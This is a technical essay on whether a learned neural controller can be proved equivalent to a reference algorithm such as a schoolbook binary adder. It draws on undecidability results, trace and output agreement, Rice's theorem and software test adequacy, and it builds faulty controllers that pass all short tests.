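# Checking a Learned Model Against a Reference Algorithm: Undecidable Equivalence, Random Tests and Proof

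## The claim and three meanings of agreement

Neural networks can learn to carry out algorithms such as addition, sorting or the simulation of a simple computer. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until its behavior fits a set of examples. Often people already know a correct procedure for the same task, which can serve as a reference algorithm. They can run the network and the reference algorithm on the same input and compare the results, but this shows agreement only on the inputs they have tried. Most algorithmic tasks have infinitely many inputs. In addition, for example, the numbers can be of any length. Computability theory (the study of which problems a program can solve), software testing and mathematical proof all bear on whether anyone can establish agreement on every input.

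In November 2025, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion described in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* how they trained small networks on worked examples of schoolbook arithmetic. For binary addition, they used 20 examples with numbers of at most three digits, and they found no errors when the trained network added numbers of up to 3,850 digits. Under the heading "Verifying Exact Learning", they argued that no general procedure can confirm that a network follows the reference algorithm on every input, because the equivalence of Turing machines is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine for every pair of machines whether they are equivalent. They therefore relied on random tests.

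### Machines that read, write and move

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a control, which is always in one of finitely many states, and an unbounded tape of cells that each hold one symbol. At each step the control reads the symbol in the current cell. A fixed table uses the state and that symbol to determine which symbol the control writes there, whether it moves left, moves right or stays, and which state it enters next. When the control enters a designated halting state, the contents of the tape are the output. Computer scientists widely accept that this simple machine can simulate anything one could reasonably call a computation.

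A Turing machine without its tape is a finite-state transducer, also known as a Mealy machine. It reads a sequence of symbols and emits one output for each, which depends on the current symbol and the current state. The state is its only memory. A transducer on its own gets all its input from outside, whereas one that controls a Turing machine produces part of its own input, because it later reads what it has written on the tape.

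A grid agent is a two-dimensional version of a Turing machine. A finite-state transducer controls it, and it works on an unbounded grid in which all but finitely many cells are blank. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 work, gives the full table of an 11-state grid agent for binary addition. The agent starts on the leftmost digit of a sum such as 101+11, written in a single row, and walks right to the plus sign. It places a marker below the last digit of the left-hand number. It then erases the last digit of the right-hand number, walks back along the row underneath while storing that digit in its state, and adds it into the column above the marker, carrying if necessary. It moves the marker one column to the left and repeats the process with the next digit. When the right-hand number has no digits left, the agent erases the plus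 sign and the marker and stops, leaving only the sum on the grid. The agent has to walk there and back for every digit, so the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the input's length.

An observer of such an agent sees which symbol it reads, which symbol it writes and where it moves, but not its state. The visible record of a run is its trace. For the sum 1+1, the adder's trace begins with these four steps: read 1, write 1, move right; read +, write +, move left; read 1, write 1, move down; read a blank, write +, move up. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, introduced traces as "policy-trajectory observations" and compared them to a blackboard lesson, where students can see what the teacher writes but not the teacher's neurons. They wanted more than input-output pairs because E. M. Gold had proved in 1967 that no algorithm can learn every computable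 function from such pairs alone, however many it sees. With traces, a learner that tries all candidate machines in order eventually succeeds, although far too slowly for practical use.

The trainable controller of 2025 is a differentiable finite-state transducer, or DFST. It replaces the list of states by a vector *h* of *d* real numbers. For each symbol *x* that the controller may read, there are three matrices, A[x], B[x] and C[x]. On reading the symbol xₜ at step *t*, the DFST computes

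hₜ₊₁ = A[xₜ] hₜ

ŝₜ = B[xₜ] hₜ

m̂ₜ = C[xₜ] hₜ

Matrix A updates the state, B scores each symbol the controller could write, and C scores each possible move. The controller writes the symbol and makes the move with the highest scores. Training adjusts the matrices and the starting vector h₀ to reduce the squared difference between these scores and the action in the reference's trace. It does not use the reference's own states.

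Any grid agent with *d* states can be written exactly in this form. State *i* becomes a vector with a 1 in place *i* and zeros elsewhere, and the matrices have a 1 wherever the agent's table has an entry. Each reference algorithm therefore has at least one perfect DFST, but this construction does not guarantee that training will find it or another controller that behaves the same.

### The result and the argument

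Papazov and colleagues built four reference agents, for addition and multiplication in binary and decimal, and trained a DFST on traces of each. The table gives the size of each training set and the longest numbers on which the best trained controller made no errors.

| Task | Training examples | Most digits in training | Dimension *d* | Most digits tested | Steps in a trace of that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
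| Binary addition | 20 | 3 | 12 | 3,850 | about 30 million |
| Decimal addition | 225 | 3 | 20 | 2,450 | about 12 million |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 5 | 32 | 600 | about 6 million |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 | 108 | 180 | about 500,000 |

The 20 examples for binary addition were all four pairs of one-digit numbers, the four pairs of three-digit numbers made of one repeated digit, and 12 other pairs chosen at random. No training trace for addition was longer than 70 steps. The tests ended when the traces became too long to fit in the graphics processor's 80 gigabytes of memory.

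The three researchers measured this result against exact learning, a standard they credit to the computer scientist Dana Angluin. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) considered a learner that must identify an unknown set, such as all pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. A method identifies the set exactly if it always halts and names a description that fits the set precisely. It has one guess, and a description that is wrong about even one pair of hands fails. Angluin's learner may submit a candidate description to an oracle, which either confirms it or returns a counterexample. Someone who has trained a network on arithmetic has no such oracle. Angluin also treated random examples as a practical substitute and proved that they give a weaker guarantee, a high probability that the description is wrong on only a small share of cases drawn from the same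 random source. Papazov and colleagues require the learner to identify the function that the reference computes, with probability 1, after observing part of the reference's computation on finitely many inputs.

Step by step, their argument for random tests runs as follows.

1. Exact learning demands correct behavior on every possible input. To verify it, one has to check whether the trained controller follows the same deterministic policy as the reference.
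2. Checking whether two grid agents follow the same policy reduces to checking whether two Turing machines are equivalent.
3. The equivalence of Turing machines is undecidable.
4. Hence no general procedure can tell, from the descriptions of the reference and the trained controller, whether their policies coincide.
5. Hence one relies on random tests to gain confidence in the trained controller.

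According to step 4, no method works for every pair of grid agents. But there were only four pairs to check, and some particular argument might still settle those four. In 2026 the same researchers proved agreement for explicit controllers that they had extracted from networks of this kind. The reduction in step 2 also goes in the wrong direction. Translating grid agents into Turing machines shows that grid agents are no harder to compare than Turing machines, but a proof of undecidability needs a translation of Turing machines into grid agents. That gap can be closed. The word "policy" is a bigger problem, because two controllers can have the same policy in more than one sense.

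### Outputs, traces and whole policies

A valid input is one on which the task is defined. For addition, that means two written numbers with a plus sign between them, so 101+11 is valid and +1+ is not. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to the sequence of symbols read so far. With these terms, the claim that a learned controller implements the reference can mean any of the following:

- Agreement on outputs: on every valid input, both leave the same result on the grid.
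- Agreement on traces: on every valid input, both read, write and move identically at every step, up to and including the stop.
- Agreement on whole policies: after every conceivable sequence of readings, both take the same action, whether or not a valid input could ever give rise to that sequence.

If the two controllers agree on whole policies, they also agree on traces. They start on the same grid, so they read the same symbol and take the same action. That leaves them in the same place on identical grids, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. Agreement on traces guarantees agreement on outputs, because the starting grid and the list of writes and moves determine the final grid. Neither implication holds in reverse, as a toy task can show.

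Suppose the input is a nonempty row of binary digits and the task is to turn every digit into 0. The reference starts on the leftmost digit and moves right, writing 0 over each digit. At the first blank it reverses, moves back over the zeros and stops at the blank to the left of the row. Its table also needs an entry for reading a 1 on the way back, which we set to "stop".

Controller P works in the opposite order, leaving the digits alone on the way out and writing the zeros on the way back. Its output is right on every input. But on the input 11, the reference begins by writing 0 where P writes 1, so their traces differ. On the input 00 the traces are identical, and anyone who had tested only rows of zeros would have concluded that P was a faithful copy.

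Controller Q's table differs from the reference's table in one entry. If Q reads a 1 on the way back, it moves left instead of stopping. Q never reads a 1 on the way back on a valid input, because by then it has turned every digit into 0. Q and the reference therefore have the same trace on every valid input. But if we feed both the readings 1, blank, 1, the reference stops and Q moves left.

That sequence cannot occur on the grid, because the controller wrote 0 into the first cell and will read 0 when it returns. Each move determines which cell the controller reads next, and each write determines what it will read when it comes back to that cell, so many sequences of symbols can never occur as readings. Papazov and colleagues note that many different transducers can therefore behave identically on all valid inputs, even after all redundant states have been merged. The restriction also makes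 learning harder. Efficient methods exist when a learner can see a transducer's response to any sequence it chooses. For grid agents observed only on valid inputs, Papazov and Flammarion proved that no method can learn every policy from a set of traces whose size is polynomial in the number of states.

The same gap appears in controllers extracted from trained networks. Papazov and colleagues extracted an explicit 17-state controller from a network trained on binary addition and proved that its trace equals that of the 11-state adder on every valid input. But the two tables differ when the first symbol is a blank, in which case the adder stops and the extracted controller moves left. The difference never arises on valid inputs because they begin with a digit. Another controller, which they extracted for the same task by a different method, has 22 states and no entry for an initial blank.

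It is not obvious which of these meanings the 2025 argument requires. Exact learning is defined as learning the right function, which means agreement on outputs. The tests, however, followed whole traces. The paragraph on verification refers to the same deterministic policy. Papazov and Flammarion had defined a policy as a partial function, fixed only for the readings an agent actually encounters, though they noted that it can be extended to all sequences.

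For whole policies, step 4 of the argument is false. At any fixed numerical precision, the vector *h* can take only finitely many values, so the DFST is a finite-state transducer, though an enormous one. Whether two finite-state transducers respond alike to all sequences is decidable, as Papazov and colleagues themselves point out (2026). Undecidability can arise only when the comparison is limited to what happens on the grid, meaning outputs and traces on valid inputs. Decidability for whole policies does not solve the verification problem, though, because whole-policy equivalence is stricter than the agreement people care about. Equivalence would prove the trained controller correct, but a lack of it would prove very little, since the 17-state controller also fails this test and yet adds without error.

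### The same outputs by different routes

All these comparisons concern behavior that an observer could record from outside. Even agreement on whole policies doesn't settle whether the network works by the same internal procedure as the reference. For example, given a DFST and any invertible matrix G, we can replace A[x] by G A[x] G⁻¹, B[x] by B[x] G⁻¹, C[x] by C[x] G⁻¹ and h₀ by G h₀. The new state vector is always G times the old one, and G and G⁻¹ cancel in the scores. In exact arithmetic, the new DFST therefore takes the same action as the old one after every sequence of readings, but with different internal numbers. Papazov and colleagues use this construction to show that infinitely many DFSTs reproduce any given grid agent.

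One could object that this is the same procedure in other coordinates. Modular addition seemed to provide a more substantial case. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to compute the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by 59. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 inputs, so one can check every output. The paper describes two procedures that both start by placing each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. In Clock, the network adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates, and finds the number at the resulting angle. In Pizza, it takes the midpoint between the two points and determines which slice of the disc contains it. An absolute value is enough for this last step, and networks compute absolute values easily.

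Each procedure gives a score to every candidate answer *c*. With w = 2πk/59 for some whole number *k* from 1 to 58, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor in the Pizza formula does not depend on *c*, and because 59 is odd it is never zero. Both formulas therefore give the correct *c* the highest score for all 3,481 pairs. They differ in how far that score is above the others. When *a* and *b* are almost opposite each other on the circle, the factor is close to zero and the Pizza scores bunch together. Zhong and colleagues used this pattern to classify their networks. In a network they classed as Pizza, once they had isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

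Later work has questioned this classification. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that clocks and pizzas are low-level variants of one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. On their account, the network combines several periodic clues, each compatible with many answers, until one answer stands out. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined trained networks that Zhong's group had published. In the first layer of the supposed Clock network, they found the same disc-shaped arrangement of inputs as in the Pizza network, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variation in a group of related neurons. They concluded that the Clock procedure is possible in theory but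 does not arise naturally in practice.

The 2023 networks are therefore no longer a reliable example of two trained models with different procedures. The logical point still holds, because the two formulas are different computations with the same answers, and no one could tell them apart from a complete table of outputs. Anyone can check whether outputs agree on this task by running 3,481 cases, but researchers were still arguing about the procedure more than two years after the first description.

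Inspecting the network's internals may not yield a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively. They tested two rival algorithms as explanations, using the common method of altering an internal value and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the network.

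Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tried the more modest task of telling whether two networks share a procedure without identifying it. They devised six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. The similarity of their internal representations, on a scale up to 1, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. So networks that use different procedures can have detectably different internal representations even when their outputs hardly differ. But they also found that "the same algorithm" has no workable definition until one chooses a level of description. Two programs that sort a list by different methods count as one algorithm if the description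 stops at "sort, then compare", and as two if it includes the individual swaps. The trace of a grid agent supplies such a level, since it records every move and every symbol read or written, but not the states.

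## Why no program can decide agreement in general

Step 3 of the 2025 argument, that Turing machine equivalence is undecidable, follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops on that input. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. We could then write a program q that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when run on its own text. If H returns "yes", q loops forever, and if H returns "no", q stops. Suppose we run q on its own text. If q stops, H must have returned "no", which means that q does not stop. If q runs forever, H must have returned "yes", which means that q stops. Either way H is wrong about q, so H cannot exist.

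Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with this result, proved that no program can tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. That problem translates easily into the halting problem and back. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that Turing's paper never mentions halting, since he designed his machines to run forever and print the digits of a number. The proof above appeared in a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

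### From halting to equivalence

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a computable translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B whose answer determines the answer to the original. A program that solves B would then also solve A, so if no program solves A, none solves B.

The halting problem reduces to the equivalence of Turing machines. For any machine N and input w, we can build two machines, E and F. E rejects every input. F ignores its own input, runs N on w, and accepts if N halts. F therefore accepts every input if N halts on w and none otherwise, so E and F accept the same inputs exactly when N never halts on w. A program that could decide equivalence could then be used to decide whether N halts on w, by comparing E and F.

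*Mapping Reductions* (Bun, 2024), a university lecture, describes two uses of a reduction from A to B. If B is decidable, so is A, and if A is undecidable, so is B. But if B is undecidable, A may be decidable or undecidable. For example, we can translate any whole number *n* into a program that stops if *n* is even and loops forever if it is odd. This reduces evenness to the halting problem, which is undecidable, yet evenness is easy to decide.

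If step 2 of the argument by Papazov and colleagues uses "reduces to" in its technical sense, policy agreement is the problem being reduced, as evenness was. The conclusion needs a reduction in the other direction, which translates Turing machines into grid agents.

A Turing machine is a grid agent that never leaves its row, so machines like E and F are already grid agents, and no program can decide whether two grid agents always produce the same output. E and F can't be used to prove the same result for traces. E stops at once while F starts to run N, so their traces differ from the beginning whether or not N ever halts. That proof needs two agents whose traces match for as long as N keeps running.

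### Two agents that look alike

The 2026 paper supplies such a pair in the proof of its Lemma 4.1. The lemma itself concerns how long test inputs would have to be, but the same construction shows that trace agreement is undecidable. For any machine N and input w, one builds two agents, S₁ and S₀, as follows. (Papazov and colleagues leave the layout on the grid open, and the one below is just one possibility.)

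1. Both agents have w and the rules of N in their tables. Their own input is a row of symbols *z*, of any length.
2. Each agent writes w on a separate row of the grid and simulates N there.
3. For every step of N, the agent crosses off one symbol of *z*. The row acts as a clock, and the simulation ends when N halts or when no symbols remain.
4. Up to this point S₁ and S₀ read, write and move identically.
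5. If N has halted, S₁ writes 1 and stops, while S₀ writes 0 and stops. If N has not halted, both write the same symbol and stop.

Suppose N halts on w after exactly 1,000 steps. The two agents then have the same trace on every input of up to 999 symbols, and on every longer input they differ in their last action. If N never halts on w, the agents have the same trace on every input. The agents therefore have the same trace on every input exactly when N never halts on w, so a program that decided trace agreement would solve the halting problem.

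Every run of S₁ and S₀ ends, even if N would run forever, because the input row runs out. Crossing off a symbol means walking to the clock and back, so the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the input's length, as it does for the schoolbook adder. *Complexity of equivalence relations and preorders from computability theory* (2013) includes a similar result for functions, that it is undecidable whether two programs compute the same function even if both always finish within quadratic time. Guaranteeing that both agents stop does not make agreement decidable, because there are still infinitely many inputs to check.

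In June 2025, Papazov and Flammarion used nearly the same pair of machines to prove that no computable function of a machine's description can bound the amount of trace data a learner needs. Their work can be used to justify step 4 for traces, and it was published five months before the argument that includes this step.

### Finding a difference and confirming agreement

A program can search for a difference between two agents' traces by listing the valid inputs in order of length, running both agents on each, and comparing their actions step by step. If the traces differ on any input, the search will eventually reach that input and the step where they differ. This works even if the agents never stop, because the search can alternate between inputs, running the first for ten steps, then the first two for twenty, and so on, so it still reaches every step of every run.

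If the agents agree, the search never ends, and its failure to find a difference so far never proves that they agree. S₁ and S₀ may have matched on every input of up to a million symbols because N never halts, or because N halts after two million steps. No program can confirm every case of agreement. If one could, we could run it alongside the search, and one of the two would always finish, which would make trace agreement decidable.

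Agreement can still be easy to confirm in particular cases. If N returns to an earlier combination of state, tape and position, it will loop forever, so S₁ and S₀ agree. As Hamkins and Nenu remark, a program can recognize both halting and such loops. The hard cases are the machines that run forever without repeating.

Even a difference in output can be impossible to confirm if a machine may run forever. Suppose one machine has stopped with the output 5 and the other is still running after a million steps. The second might still stop with 5 or it might never stop, and we may not find out by waiting longer. Lecture notes from the University of Washington turn this into a proof by adding a machine G that accepts every input. F accepts everything if N halts on w and nothing otherwise, so it differs from G exactly when N never halts. A program that confirmed every difference in output would therefore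 confirm every case in which a machine runs forever. So would a program that confirmed every agreement, because E and F agree exactly when N never halts. Neither program can exist, because running it alongside a simulation of N, which confirms every case of halting, would solve the halting problem.

Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to classify undecidable problems by the "for every" and "there is" phrases needed to state them. The condition after these phrases must be one that a program can check.

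- N halts on w: *there is* a number of steps after which N has stopped. Problems of this form belong to the level Σ₁.
- Two agents have the same traces: *for every* valid input and every step number, both take the same action at that step. This is the level Π₁.
- Two machines have the same outputs: *for every* input and every number of steps after which one of them has stopped, *there is* a number of steps after which the other has stopped with the same result. This is the level Π₂.

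| Comparison | Can a search find every difference? | Can any program confirm every agreement? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | Yes | No | Π₁ |
| Outputs, both machines always stop | Yes | No | Π₁ |
| Outputs, a machine may run forever | No | No | Π₂ |

Agreement on outputs is harder to decide than agreement on traces. An oracle for the halting problem would settle trace agreement, because it could determine whether the search for a difference between two traces ever stops. It would not be enough for output agreement, which is at the level Π₂. Turing's 1936 paper centered on another problem at this level, whether a machine prints infinitely many digits. *On the Complexity of Equivalence of Specifications of Infinite Objects* (2012) places the comparison of functional programs by their observable behavior at the same level, and concludes that no proof system can be complete for either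 equality or inequality there.

### With the reference held fixed

The discussion so far concerns programs that take any pair of machines as input. Narrowing an undecidable problem sometimes makes it decidable, and checking a network trained to add is a narrower problem, because the reference is always the schoolbook adder and only the learned controller varies.

No program can decide in general whether two machines give the same outputs, even if one of the machines is fixed. The textbook proof already fixes one, as in lecture slides from York University (2012) that compare an arbitrary machine with one that rejects everything. The same argument works with the adder as the fixed machine. For any machine N and input w, we can build a controller K that first runs N on w in an empty part of the grid. If N halts, K cleans up and adds the two numbers in the usual way, and otherwise it never produces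 any output. K therefore adds correctly exactly when N halts on w, so a program that could decide whether a controller adds correctly would solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalizes this construction. If a property depends only on which function a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide which ones have it. "Computes the sum of two numbers" is such a property.

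Even if the learned controller is guaranteed to stop, no program can decide in general whether its outputs match the reference algorithm's. We can build a controller that adds correctly, except that its result is too large by one if N halts on w within as many steps as the input has symbols. This controller always stops, and it is a correct adder exactly when N never halts on w. Without the guarantee, the problem is harder. If K runs N on K's own input instead of on w, then K adds correctly on every input exactly when N halts on every input. *Program Synthesis is $\Sigma_3^0$-Complete* (2024) lists the question of whether a program halts on every input among the hardest at the level Π₂.

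Neural networks can run into the same difficulty without a grid. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proved that no program can decide whether two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, assign the same weight to every string. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) compared networks with a fixed one-state automaton. The automaton flips a fair coin to decide whether to add another letter or stop, so a string of *n* letters has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. For any program N and input w, they constructed a network that simulates N on w in its hidden values. The network gives the same probabilities as the automaton until N halts and different ones afterwards, so the two agree on every string if and only if N never halts.

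Their proof relies on numbers of unlimited precision, because the network stores N's entire tape in the digits of its hidden values. At fixed precision, a recurrent network has finitely many states, so its memory is limited. A grid agent has unlimited memory even at fixed precision, but that memory is the grid, and everything the agent writes there appears in the trace. A learned controller that has to copy the reference's trace therefore cannot also run a long simulation, as K does.

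### Copying the visible actions

Rice's theorem concerns what a program accepts, not the steps the machine takes, as a footnote in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* stresses, so it does not apply to traces. For example, we can decide whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776 by running it and counting the steps. Papazov and colleagues do not say whether trace agreement is decidable when the reference is fixed. The answer below is a derivation from their definitions, not a published theorem.

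Let R be the reference and L a learned controller. As long as L has copied every action of R, it reads what R reads. So if L ever departs from R, it first differs after a sequence of readings that R produces on some valid input. We can therefore ignore L's own grid, feed R's readings into both tables, and look for a point where the actions differ. Papazov and Flammarion had already described a trace this way, as a transducer's response to the machine's own readings.

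Because both tables are finite, a finite automaton that tracks the two current states can recognize every sequence of readings after which R and L act differently. L has the same trace as R on all valid inputs exactly when R never produces any of these sequences. R alone determines which sequences it can produce, so whether a program can decide if any given L agrees with R depends on how complicated that set of sequences is.

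The earlier toy reference turns a row of digits into zeros. On a row of *n* digits, it reads *n* digits, a blank, *n* zeros and another blank. An automaton with a stack can recognize such sequences by adding a token for every digit and removing one for every zero. A textbook algorithm determines whether an automaton with a stack and an ordinary finite automaton have any sequence in common, so for this reference, a single program can decide trace agreement for every learned controller.

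The binary adder has more complicated readings, because it passes over the same digits again in every round, but its case is decidable too. Picture the two numbers one above the other with their last digits aligned, and under each column the carry that enters it. Let a finite automaton walk back and forth along this strip, with one pebble to mark the column the adder has reached. After checking the carries, the automaton can work out every symbol that the adder reads:

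- To the right of the pebble, the adder has finished its work. Each digit of the sum depends only on the two digits and the carry in its column.
- From the pebble leftwards, the grid still holds the left-hand number, changed by at most one carry.
- For the adder's walks across blank cells, the automaton can measure the distance by walking along the strip.

The automaton passes each symbol to the tables of the adder and of L, and accepts the strip if their actions ever differ. By a classical theorem, one pebble does not let such an automaton recognize any more sets of strips than it could without one. A program can therefore convert it into an ordinary finite automaton and check whether that automaton accepts any strip. If it accepts none, L produces the same trace as the adder on every sum. The same argument applies to a decimal adder that follows the same steps. A DFST has far too many states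 for any computer to carry out the conversion, but the question is still decidable in principle.

With other references, trace agreement is still undecidable. The 2026 paper also trains networks on a universal agent, which can simulate any Turing machine described on the grid. A variant of such an agent can serve as the reference. Its input is a machine description, an input for that machine and a row of marks. The reference reads all of this from end to end, then simulates the machine for as many steps as there are marks, writes 1 if the machine has halted and 0 if not, and stops. For any machine N and input w, let L be a copy of the reference that also remembers whether it read the description of N followed by w. If it did and the reference would write 1, L writes 0. Otherwise, L does what the reference does. L therefore agrees with the reference on every input exactly when N never halts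 on w. This means no program can decide which controllers copy the reference, even though the reference is the same for all N and w and always stops.

This argument leaves the question open for multiplication. The pebble automaton works for addition because it can recover each digit on the grid from nearby columns and a carry. A digit in the middle of a product depends on many digits of both numbers, and a finite automaton cannot keep track of them all.

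### One procedure for all pairs, or a proof for one

Undecidability is a property of infinite collections of questions. For a single pair of controllers the answer is either yes or no, so either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) similarly points out that Rice's theorem does not rule out settling whether a particular function has a given property. Even among the pairs S₁ and S₀, which were built to prove undecidability, many are easy to settle. For example, if N's only rule is to keep moving right, N never halts, which proves that the two agents agree on every input.

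Because agreement is undecidable, no formal system that proves only true statements, and whose proofs a program can check, can prove every true case of agreement between pairs like S₁ and S₀. If one could, a program could confirm every true case by going through all possible proofs in order, which is impossible. Agreement, where it holds, is always provable for a learned controller with the binary adder's trace, provided the system is strong enough to verify the pebble argument, because a completed run of that decision procedure would itself be a proof.

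## Why no computable test length is enough, and when a finite test set is

We could stop searching for a difference between two agents' traces if we knew a length such that agents that agree on every input up to that length agree on all inputs. Such a length exists for agents of any given size, but whether a program can compute it depends on which agents we allow.

### A controller that counts to three

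Papazov and colleagues constructed a controller that passes every short test of binary addition but fails when the left-hand number has more than three digits. The 11-state adder stays in one state during its first pass over the left-hand number. The faulty controller replaces that state with four, which record whether it has read zero, one, two or three digits, giving it 14 states in all. If it reaches the plus sign in any of these four states, it continues exactly like the adder. If it reads a fourth digit first, it stops.

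The two traces are therefore identical whenever the left-hand number has at most three digits, however long the right-hand number is. On 1111+1 they differ at the fourth step, where the adder moves right and the faulty 14-state controller stops. The adder ends with 10000 on the grid, while the controller leaves 1111+1. There are 14 binary numbers of one to three digits, counting those with leading zeros, so a tester could try all 196 pairs and find no difference. For multiplication, a similar 38-state controller stops at the sixth digit of the left-hand number. It matches the 32-state reference on all 3,844 pairs of numbers with up to five digits.

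These examples matter for training too, because a network that reproduced all 196 traces could have learned either the adder or the faulty controller. For each of the two tasks, Papazov and colleagues trained six configurations of a network large enough to represent the faulty controller, and five of the six made no errors up to the longest numbers tested. They do not claim that the sixth had learned the faulty controller. Training seems to favor rules that do not depend on length, although the examples do not require such rules.

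One test with a four-digit number on the left is enough to reveal the 14-state controller's fault. With a longer counter, the fault appears only on longer numbers, but each extra digit requires one more state. A controller of this kind needs 5,011 states to match the adder on left-hand numbers of up to 5,000 digits. Other kinds of controller may need far fewer, so a small controller that passes such long tests could still be wrong.

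That conclusion would be wrong. Papazov and colleagues do not discuss the following controller, but one can build it from their table for the adder. For each digit of the right-hand number, the adder walks from the column it is working on to the end of that number. Both ends of this walk shift left by one cell per round, so every walk crosses the same number of cells, which is one more than the original number of digits in the right-hand number. The controller counts the cells of the first walk modulo 2, which only requires remembering whether the count is even or odd. It counts the second walk modulo 3, and the next four modulo 5, 7, 11 and 13. If any count leaves a remainder, the controller behaves like the adder from then on. If all six remainders are zero, it stops early.

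All six are zero only if the number of cells is a multiple of 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 30,030. The controller needs just 89 states and adds correctly unless the right-hand number has 30,029 digits, 60,059 digits, and so on. A test with 40,000 digits would also miss the fault.

### A length that exists but that no program can compute

For a fixed set of symbols, there are finitely many controllers with at most 100 states. Any two of them with different traces have a shortest valid input on which the traces differ. The length of the longest of these inputs is a sufficient test length for all controllers of that size, and the same reasoning applies to any other size.

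No program can compute this length, or even an upper limit on it, for every size. If one could, we could use it to find out whether the simulated machine N ever halts. The traces of agents S₁ and S₀ differ only on inputs long enough for N to halt, and both agents always stop, so we could run them on every input up to the computed length and check whether their traces differ. Papazov and colleagues prove their Lemma 4.1 this way.

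Researchers in software testing met the same obstacle in the 1970s. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, called a set of test inputs reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. By this definition, every program has a reliable set with at most one input, because one failing input is enough for an incorrect program and the empty set is enough for a correct one. But Howden proved that no computable strategy produces a reliable set for every program. We can see why from the controller that adds correctly until N halts and then gives results that are too large by one. If a strategy gave us a finite reliable set for this controller, we could run those tests and learn whether N ever halts.

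Other researchers had hoped to find a general criterion for thorough testing, so that passing any test set that met it would prove a program correct. According to *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), Howden's result turned the field towards practical approximations, such as running every branch of the program at least once. This would catch the 14-state controller if the tester could see its table, because one entry is used only when the controller reads a fourth digit. The adder's table alone doesn't show that a test needs a fourth digit.

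Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin connected test sets with program equivalence in 1982. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) restate Budd and Angluin's two notions of correctness in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*. In the first, the tester has a correct program for comparison, and a test set is reliable if the tested program's agreement with the correct one on that set implies agreement on every input. In the second, the tester has only a collection of candidate programs, at least one of which is correct, and a test set is adequate for a program P if it distinguishes P from every candidate not equivalent to P.

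Bergadano and Gunetti show how to build an adequate test set when the collection of candidates is finite and equivalence within it is decidable. The procedure looks for a candidate that agrees with P on all the tests chosen so far. If the candidate is equivalent to P, the procedure discards it. If not, the procedure finds an input on which the two differ and adds it to the tests. Each round eliminates at least one candidate, so the procedure ends. Without a way to decide equivalence, it could search forever for a difference that doesn't exist.

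If both programs belong to a known finite set, a few tests can be enough even when the set is large. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proved that the expected number of test points needed is at most the logarithm of the set's size. This result does not limit how long the tests must be.

All of this depends on the collection containing a correct program. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues used mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program and checks whether the tests detect them. They justified their collection by assuming that a competent programmer's program is close to a correct one even when it is wrong. This assumption has no obvious equivalent for a network, since nobody wrote its rules. It is also unclear what "close" should mean. The 14-state controller differs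 from the adder by only three states, yet it fails on every left-hand number with more than three digits.

### When a program can compute the length

The same question arises in machine learning, where it concerns how long training examples must be for a learner to get every longer input right. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) studied rules that answer yes or no for every string of zeros and ones. They proved that a program can compute a sufficient length from the size of the rules if and only if a program can decide whether two rules are equivalent.

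One direction repeats the argument about S₁ and S₀. If we can compute a sufficient length, we can decide whether two rules are equivalent by comparing them on every string up to that length. For the other direction, suppose we can decide equivalence. Then we can list all rules up to the given size and pick out the pairs that are not equivalent. For each of these pairs, we search for the shortest string on which the two rules differ, and the search must succeed because such a string exists. The length of the longest string we find is sufficient.

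This second argument also works for the binary adder. A program can decide whether a controller has the adder's trace, so it can also compute a sufficient test length for controllers with at most a given number of states. For a limit of 89 states, the length must allow for right-hand numbers of at least 30,029 digits.

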